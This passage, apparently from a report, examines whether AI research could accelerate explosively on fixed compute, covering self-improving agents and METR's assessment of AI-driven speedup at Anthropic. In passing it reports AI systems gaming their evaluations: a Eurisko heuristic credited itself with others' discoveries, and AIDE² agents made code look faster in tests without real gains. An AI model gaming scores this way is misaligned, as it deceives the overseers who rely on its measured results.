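One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computation at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. When wages double relative to the price of computation, research computation per employee rises about sixfold. If the two inputs have equal weights and computation stays fixed, a thousandfold rise in labour would make progress about 330 times as fast, and further labour would continue to speed it up without limit.

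Whitfill and Wu then replaced computation with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research computation divided by training computation. Computation became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computation, as if they could not do without those experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows too.

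The two results have opposite implications for an explosion. In the conditions below, *λ* is the benefit of having more researchers at once, and *γ* is the weight on computation:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 | Returns to research effort, *r*, above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1 | *r* above 1/(1 − *γ*), or above 3 if computation has two-thirds of the weight |
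| Below 1 | *φ* > 1 | Past progress that makes ideas easier to find |

An explosion is plausible at an elasticity of 2.58, because several estimates of *r* are above 1, but very unlikely at an elasticity near zero. If *φ* were above 1, progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The first version leaves out one of Davidson's main points, that better algorithms can increase the number of experiments as well as the number of automated researchers. Its equations include only the increase in researchers. If each doubling of efficiency doubled both, it would also double the total research input, whatever the elasticity. An explosion would then again require only that *φ* + *λ* be above 1. The elasticity is therefore decisive mainly if experiments have to stay close to the frontier.

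The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. The staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu filled in many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and had to guess which chips each company was using. Their only figure for research computation came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

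This last assumption, that research computation is always a third of training computation, weakens the second estimate the most because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. The estimate is supposed to show how companies trade off researchers against these experiments, but only the number of researchers varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed much.

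The first estimate is not robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation another way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. They also point out that if the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their findings inconclusive.

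### How long training runs delay progress

A company has to train each new generation of models before it can use them, even if it can run plenty of experiments. Forethought names this as the second major obstacle to an explosion, after the fixed supply of computation for experiments. If every training run took three months, the company could finish only four a year. Reaching Davidson's 100,000-fold gain in a year would then require almost 18 times as much effective compute for each generation as for the one before.

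The company can use software improvements to shorten its runs, but any gain it uses for speed can't also increase capability. Suppose its first run takes 116 days and software becomes four times as efficient between one run and the next. If the company puts the whole gain into capability, every run still takes 116 days. Five runs take 580 days, and the fifth has 256 times the effective compute of the first. If it instead uses a factor of two from each gain to shorten the next run and the other factor of two to increase capability, the five runs take 116, 58, 29, 14.5 and 7.25 days. It finishes in about 225 days, but the last run has only 16 times the effective compute of the first.

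Shorter runs also leave less time for research. To keep to the second schedule, the automated researchers would have to find a fourfold improvement in 58 days, then in 29, then in about two weeks. Training time therefore limits how sudden an explosion could be, especially at the start, when runs are longest. It matters much less to the hypothesis, which doesn't depend on progress happening by a particular date.

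### How researchers could test the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill proposed an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of computation. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to run it, but with the amount of research labour also varied at random. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents instead of human researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both.

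The size of the change would matter. With equal weights, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 41 percent at *ρ* = 0 and by 38 percent at *ρ* = −0.4, a difference too small for any survey of managers to detect. Cutting a team's computation to one-hundredth would be much more informative, because progress would be 10 times slower at *ρ* = 0 and about 26 times slower at *ρ* = −0.4. Even that would not show whether ideas found with small experiments work in the largest models. Only a company able to train such models could check this.

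New data may not settle the argument. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that experts who disagree about automated research also make different assumptions about how AI research works. The same results could therefore fit several of their views.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the closest thing to a result so far. It tested how well AI models and people choose experiments when computation is scarce. Each participant worked on open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data, with at most 40 hours of computation on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The participant described each experiment, and the same AI programmer carried it out for everyone, so coding skill made no difference. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared 20 models with the best human attempt at each of eight problems.

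They measured how much less computation a model needed to reach a given score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

This supports Davidson's claim that better researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. But the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. The models were rapidly getting better at matching human results with fewer resources, but were improving more slowly at exceeding those results. A system that has to surpass human level on fixed chips needs both abilities.

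Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could reduce the need for experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then needed less computation to reach the same score, by a factor of about 1.4. The 95 percent range for that factor was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. The total cost of a run rose by 53 percent.

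In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of that gap by about October 2030.

Jaffe and Sherburn then applied their results to the feedback loop, which Cunningham and colleagues had found too weak to sustain itself. On TasteVal, models since December 2025 have gotten about 15 percent more out of the same experiments for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI ran every part of a company's research, adding this gain would make the loop self-sustaining across most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only on optimistic assumptions,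 and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

The extrapolation assumes that skill on one chip carries over to the largest training runs, which the sceptics dispute. The problems also came with fast, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could have been due to chance.

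None of the 540 final solutions classified contained a component new to the research literature. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. The human experts invented nothing new either, so the test may have been too short for invention. But if progress on fixed chips depends on finding another idea as important as the Transformer, skill at getting more from small experiments may not be enough.

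## What self-improving programs have achieved on a fixed machine

TasteVal measures how well AI models improve other models. Programs that modify their own code come closest to testing the hypothesis directly, and several have made real gains without new hardware. But nearly all of these programs leave the underlying AI model unchanged, and their gains tend to shrink as a run goes on.

### Eurisko and the bootstrap fallacy

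In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics. It began with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, and used rules of thumb called heuristics to combine and modify them. AM rediscovered prime numbers, but its heuristics never changed, and eventually they stopped producing anything interesting. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could modify its heuristics too. It designed fleets that won national war-game tournaments in 1981 and 1982, though Lenat guided it as it ran and credited himself with about 60 percent of the first win.

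Eurisko's progress also stalled. Lenat and a colleague offered an explanation in 1983. AM stored its concepts as very short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to a short mathematical definition in Lisp often produces another meaningful one. Heuristics took many more lines to write, so small changes usually ruined them. Eurisko also had trouble judging its own work. One heuristic earned a high rating by adding its own name to the records of discoveries that other heuristics had made.

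After decades of similar disappointments, many AI researchers dismissed the idea of a machine improving itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reviews the arguments for and against this view. Hall accepts that every learning program so far had stalled, and that animals seem to have a ceiling too, since chimpanzees learn a lot but will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. But evolution also searches by making small changes, and by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Hall is most persuaded by the example of science. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, yet science as a whole shows no sign of an upper limit, and a machine with human-level intelligence could imitate the whole scientific community.

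Like Good's argument, this one begins with a machine that is already generally intelligent. Science also depends on a constant supply of new observations. But Lenat's explanation suggests that Eurisko failed partly because it made changes with almost no knowledge of which would work. A language model trained on millions of programs can propose changes that are much more likely to work.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

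Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a programming agent that does this. The agent can rewrite the code that surrounds its language model, including its instructions, tools and working methods. The model itself, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stays fixed. The first version of the agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round works as follows:

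1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising versions attempt 200 in total.
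5. Every version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of choosing a version as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its working offspring. A version that solves half the tasks but already has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves only 20 percent and has no offspring gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to pick it. This helps the search escape dead ends. The best agent's line of descent includes two versions that scored lower than their own parents.

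Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two tests. SWE-bench consists of real problems from software projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran simpler variants for comparison:

| Variant | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The agent that makes the edits never improves | 39% | 28% |
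| Always builds on the best version so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

Many of the changes were ones a human programmer might make. The agent learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to try several solutions and pick the best. Trying several solutions takes more computation per task, so part of the gain may come from using more computation rather than using the same amount better.

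With an editor that never improved, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench. Letting the editor improve raised the gain to 30 points. It also raised the share of new versions that could still edit code from about a third to a half, which suggests that the system got better at modifying itself. But the full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the variants with a fixed editor or no archive cost about $10,000 each.

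### The ceiling set by a frozen model

On Polyglot, the agent attempted the tasks with a weaker model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and its score on the full test rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the starting agent Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, it scored 32 percent without any of the improvements and only 33.3 percent with all of them. Replacing the model therefore raised the score slightly more than 80 rounds of self-editing did, and most of the changes the agent had made for the weaker model were of little use to the stronger one.

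The improvements found on SWE-bench carried over better to other models. They raised the score from 19 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23 to 33 percent with o3-mini. But the improved code still scored almost twice as high with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with o3-mini.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits what the system can achieve. An agent could in principle rewrite its training code and produce a better model, but they left this for later because it takes so much computation. They also don't know whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that work on software agents now uses the term "recursive self-improvement" to describe loops that improve something outside a frozen model. Recursive self-improvement in this sense already exists, but it is much weaker than the kind the hypothesis requires.

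Two successors changed how the search works. Liu and colleagues explain that the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates the potential of a whole line of descent, because an agent's current score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Live-SWE-Agent improves its tools while working on a problem instead of between runs, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### An AI research agent with a fixed budget

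Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested self-improvement without letting the agent spend more. Their company, Weco AI, makes software agents that carry out AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a high score. In its system AIDE², an outer agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the code of an inner agent running on Gemini 3 Flash, while both models stay fixed. The inner agent gets a set amount of money per task to cover both model use and experiments. The outer agent keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data the inner agent never sees.

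In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 on the same tasks for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four other tests, including one on weather forecasting, which the tasks used to select rewrites didn't cover. This is good evidence that better code can get more research out of the same model and budget.

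One useful change was to put a short summary of the agent's past attempts in each prompt instead of the full history. This made prompts between 7 and 50 times shorter, depending on the test, so the same money could pay for more attempts. The agent also acquired a rule for avoiding results that were high only by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the test runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice.

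The final agent also cheated less. On a separate set of tasks, Srikanth and colleagues measured how often an agent made code look faster in an isolated test without a matching gain in real use. This rate fell from 55 to 32 percent, although the selection process had not measured it.

Improvements became rarer as the run went on. The outer agent found two within its first six attempts, but needed 79 more attempts to find the other five, and its last 14 attempts all failed. Of two further runs, one produced only two accepted rewrites and the other only four.

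### AlphaEvolve and the effect of repeated 1 percent gains

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has improved the code that trains an AI model. An engineer gives it a program, marks the parts it may change and supplies a test that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then takes some of the best earlier versions from a database and prompts Gemini models to propose changes. It runs and scores the new versions, adds the good ones to the database and repeats the cycle.

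AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one part of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the models whose training it sped up could later power it. But engineers still chose the problem and wrote the test, and AlphaEvolve's own search method did not change.

If each improvement cuts the remaining training time by 1 percent, the time left after *n* improvements is 0.99^*n* of the original. For the 29-day training run in the earlier example, this gives:

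| Number of 1 percent cuts | Share of training time left | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 28.7 days |
| 10 | 90% | 26.2 days |
| 69 | 50% | 14.5 days |
| 100 | 37% | 10.6 days |
| 229 | 10% | 2.9 days |

The lower estimates put software progress at about threefold a year. To match that, a company would need 109 such cuts a year, or one every three to four days. A tenfold yearly gain would take 229 cuts, or one about every day and a half.

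They could not all come from the same piece of code. If running it 1.23 times as fast saves 1 percent of the total, it originally took up a share *f* of the training time such that

*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

which makes *f* about 5 percent. Eliminating the rest of that code's running time would save only about another 4 percent of the total. A long series of small cuts therefore requires many different parts of the training process to improve, and larger gains would probably have to come from a better learning method. AlphaEvolve's developers called its effect on its own improvement moderate and expected each turn of that loop to take months.

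### Contests to train a small model on the same chips

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows more directly how much faster software can become on a fixed machine. Contestants race to train a small language model, similar to the smallest version of GPT-2, to a set accuracy in predicting text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The original program took 45 minutes in mid-2024. By early 2025 the record was just under three minutes, about 15 times faster.

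That is faster than most estimates of yearly software progress, but people rather than AI agents made those early gains, and the task was unusually easy to speed up. Contestants started with a program that nobody had fully optimised, and they could tailor every detail to one small model and one target.

Researchers then turned the contest into a test for AI, the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025). An agent receives the program behind one record and has to match the next record. Agents in mid-2025 struggled to reproduce known improvements even when given hints that described them in detail.

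Less than a year later, an agent was finding improvements of its own. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training program of a small model on a single chip. The agent tests each change with a five-minute training run and keeps it if the model predicts text better. In about two days of work on a 12-layer model, the agent found about 20 useful changes, all of which also helped a 24-layer model. On a separate leaderboard for training a model as capable as GPT-2, the changes cut training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11 percent.

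The agent found all of that gain, which equals about eleven successive 1 percent cuts. The result also supports Davidson's view that small experiments can predict what will work in larger ones, though a 24-layer model is still tiny compared with a leading one. But the improvement did not feed back into the agent, because the model it was training was far too weak to do research. For that to happen, an agent would have to improve the training of a model at least as capable as the one it runs on, and a single chip can't train such a model in five minutes.

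As of July, no AI could build a complete, improved copy of itself, according to Schlak (2026), *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Schlak quotes Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, as saying that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

### Whether any system has become better at improving itself

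An agent can get better at programming or research without getting better at finding further improvements. To tell the two apart, researchers have to give an old improver and a new one the same starting agent and the same resources, then compare the agents they produce. Liu and colleagues review several experiments that come close to this comparison.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure for deciding what to improve, and the agent could not change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit that procedure too. Their system first worked on predicting which research papers AI conferences would accept and on writing the rules that reward a simulated robot during training. They then froze the improver it had developed and had it build agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

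After 50 rounds, the best of those agents agreed with human graders 63 percent of the time. In the same number of rounds, the system's original improver typically produced agents that scored zero. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues transferred only the agent that had done the earlier jobs, the score reached 10 percent.

The starting score of zero makes the contrast look larger than it is. The starting agent scored nothing because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to produce the right one. The same problem affected the paper-prediction task, where the score rose from 0 to 71 percent, though random guessing would score about 50 percent.

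The advantage also faded in longer runs. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the system keep changing its improver for 200 rounds, it reached 64 percent with the transferred improver and 61 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier experience may have helped the system learn faster without raising the level it could reach. *Hyperagents* states that the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The language models, tasks and scoring method all stayed fixed.

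In what they call an ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues examined whether AIDE²'s self-improved agent was better at proposing rewrites than the engineers' agent. They used the inner agent from the middle of their run as the outer agent, which proposes the rewrites. Three runs with this agent ended at an average score of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with the engineers' agent. The self-improved agent seemed to reach that level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to show a difference. The original run had ended at 0.778. Such similar results from different outer agents suggest that the frozen model, or the test itself, limited scores to about 0.78.

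The most favourable result comes from MetaRSI-v1, a system that can produce new training data, edit the program around its model and retrain the model's parameters (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *MetaRSI / RSI2*). It can also revise how it chooses and orders these changes. The same model is used for every role in the process, so the gains do not come from a stronger AI teaching it.

Liu and colleagues report that in the second round, the revised improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Over five rounds, they added 26.2 and 20.7 points in total. The revised improver did better, but with either one, each round tended to add less than the one before. Some of that slowdown may come from the tests, since a system that already solves most of the problems has fewer points left to gain. The comparison also excludes the resources used to revise the improver, which the researchers counted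 separately.

Nobody has shown a system becoming steadily better at improving itself over many generations. Liu and colleagues regard the positive results as specific to the settings that produced them, not as proof that the process can keep accelerating. For the hypothesis to hold, gains need only continue until the system is general, but these experiments were too short to show whether they would.

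### Fields where a computer cannot check the result

Every one of these programs needs a score to determine which changes to keep. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69 percent of them rely on answers a machine can check, such as software tests or multiple-choice questions. They also looked for working improvement loops in 22 fields and found 55. In 53 of these, the system could check its work with an exact test, a simulation or an attempt to reproduce a known result. Of the other two, one was in robotics and one was for a narrow legal task.

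More effort has not yet changed this pattern. The number of loops in the survey more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the 33 new ones depended on laboratory experiments or expert judgement. Models already answer exam-style questions on economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy about as well as questions in many fields where self-improvement works, but nobody can automatically score most of the practical work in those five.

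A generally intelligent system has to do well in such fields too, but mathematical training has so far improved other abilities only unevenly. Yang told Schlak that verification is the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. If an AI can't tell whether its new version is better, it may stop improving after one round.

Jeff Clune, who helped develop both the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, thinks researchers already have solutions to all the obstacles to self-improving AI and only need to refine them. He gives about a 10 percent chance that such AI will exist within two years and a 50 percent chance within five. He has a financial interest in being right because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build it.

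## What the laboratories' own records show

Programs such as AIDE² leave the underlying model unchanged, but an AI company can use its models to help train their successors. In 2026, outside researchers who examined the effect of this at Anthropic concluded that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. But Anthropic was also adding chips throughout, so it is hard to say what would have happened on fixed hardware.

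### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's staff spent about as many hours at Anthropic between mid-August and late October as two and a half full-time employees would, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

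METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| How METR made the estimate | Growth in scores since October 2025, compared with before |
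|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times as fast |
| 95 percent interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on LessWrong. The earlier trend was therefore about 15 points a year, so Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

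The choice of analysis matters a lot, since a figure of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less finely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. The tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

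Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with steady progress before and after. The unreleased models do not fit that pattern, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well.

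The difference matters because dprkay treats Mythos as a new and larger family of models. A jump from building a larger model would show the effect of more computation, while a steeper slope afterwards is better evidence that AI was helping. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP is consistent with this.

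Anthropic produced similar numbers. In a public report in August, it described AI's effect on the pace of its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

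The factor of two matters to Anthropic because of a threshold in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the threshold is reached when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, calling it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

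### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

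Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained unsure how to interpret much of it.

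Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much research labour AI must be adding. Capability depends on effective compute, so if training computation did not grow any faster than before, software must have more than doubled its pace. For example, if each had supplied half of the earlier progress, software would now have to improve three times as fast:

0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour has risen above its old trend, labour must have grown by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so sustaining the faster pace takes even more labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, as if each researcher did ten days of work every day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times.

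The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that experiment compute probably did not stay on its old trend. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has good reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

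Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour and *C* is experiment compute. If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies experiment compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the resulting acceleration and computation for 45 percent. Applied to METR's 80 percent, this gives 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to the extra computation. The remaining 20 percent still has some other cause.

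Comments from Anthropic employees to METR give this view some support. One said that researchers could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on writing code.

But Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives. Tadepalli also assumes that each additional unit of computation costs the same, although a company short of chips may have to take them from training or paying customers. Under this model, AI would account for the full 80 percent only if the cost of additional computation rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of computation. That seems high, but outsiders don't know how scarce chips were inside Anthropic.

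If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's estimate of the added labour is too high as well. If experiment compute had also tripled, tripling the pace of software progress would need only three times the labour rather than nine.

### Why more AI-written code does not mean equally fast research

AI companies also publish figures on how much of the work their models do. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) warns that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. AI may also write longer programs than a person would for the same purpose.

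Kwa nonetheless thinks the figure is informative. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, several standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. The result depends on how much coding contributes to output. For instance, if code has a third of the weight in a researcher's output and nothing else changes, eight times as much code doubles that output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

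Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research and development that AI performs. According to Anthropic's figures, the share AI performed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

This is a large change in who does the work, but it doesn't measure speed. If AI took over 26 percent of the work and people needed no time to supervise it, the same staff could complete about 1.35 times as much. The gain would be smaller if the AI's tasks were less valuable than the rest, or if its results took a long time to check. It could also be larger, because the 26 percent excludes work that people still direct closely, and AI can speed up that work too.

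Staff surveys ask directly about productivity, which people find hard to judge. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) said AI had made them three times as fast but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Presumably they spent much of the time they saved on work that had not been worth doing before. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and its framing of the questions.

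Outside estimates from earlier in the year were much lower than Cotra's tenfold figure. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that the gain amounted to every employee doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

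Such doubts were reasonable, but some sceptical forecasts proved too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's main estimate is well above that range, though its estimate for all developers is only slightly above it.

### Progress on tasks that need judgement

Most of Anthropic's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Two weeks later, METR published a broader test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In its earlier results, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. The new test added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

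Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. When models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

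Designing good tests is part of AI research, and people supply much of the judgement it requires. The acceleration at Anthropic therefore shows that AI can speed up research with this human help. It is weaker evidence that AI could do so alone, or that it is acquiring every ability that general intelligence requires.

### Google DeepMind's October report and November interview

In October, Google DeepMind came to a very different conclusion about its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of capability had been rising at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent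 of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more computation and organisational investment.

But Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and how quickly they came out, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. The interview was published on November 29, after Google had released four of the models between October 13 and November 18. AI agents already control part of the computation used to develop future versions, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

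Both accounts could be true. AI may have become more useful after the October report, which covered only the first of the four models. AI can also be a major cause of progress without making progress faster than before. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the same rate.

More frequent releases don't settle the question either, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. The October report compared capability with an earlier trend, so it is better evidence about speed than the interview is. But it is the company's own assessment, and Google DeepMind's index may not be comparable with Anthropic's.

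### Why growing chip supplies leave the hypothesis untested

Every leading laboratory was adding chips during this period. METR found that training computation grew no faster than before, so it did not cause the acceleration. But the ordinary growth in computation still contributed to each year's gains, so the finding does not show that progress would have kept the same pace without new chips.

Suppose again that training computation and software each supplied half of Anthropic's former progress, and that software progress then became three times as fast. In one year, Anthropic would make as much progress as it used to make in two, with 0.5 years' worth coming from more training computation and 1.5 from software. If its training computation had stayed constant, it would still progress 1.5 times as fast as before.

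The result is less favourable if experiment compute tripled along with labour, as Tadepalli's argument suggests it might have. With experiment compute on its old trend, three times the labour would have made software progress only 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Software would then have contributed about 0.9 years of progress at the former rate, instead of 1.5, and AI's help would have only roughly offset the lost growth in training computation.

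Fixed hardware would be a stricter limit than the old trend in experiment compute, because that trend was upward and would have to stop. Automated researchers also run on chips, so adding more of them would leave fewer chips for experiments. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use 10,000 times as much computation with their own models as members of the public do. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to take computation from something else to increase that use.

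METR's view that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year has the same limitation, because it is a forecast about Anthropic, whose supply of compute is growing. In Tadepalli's reading, the part about experiment compute is true because Anthropic can get more of it.

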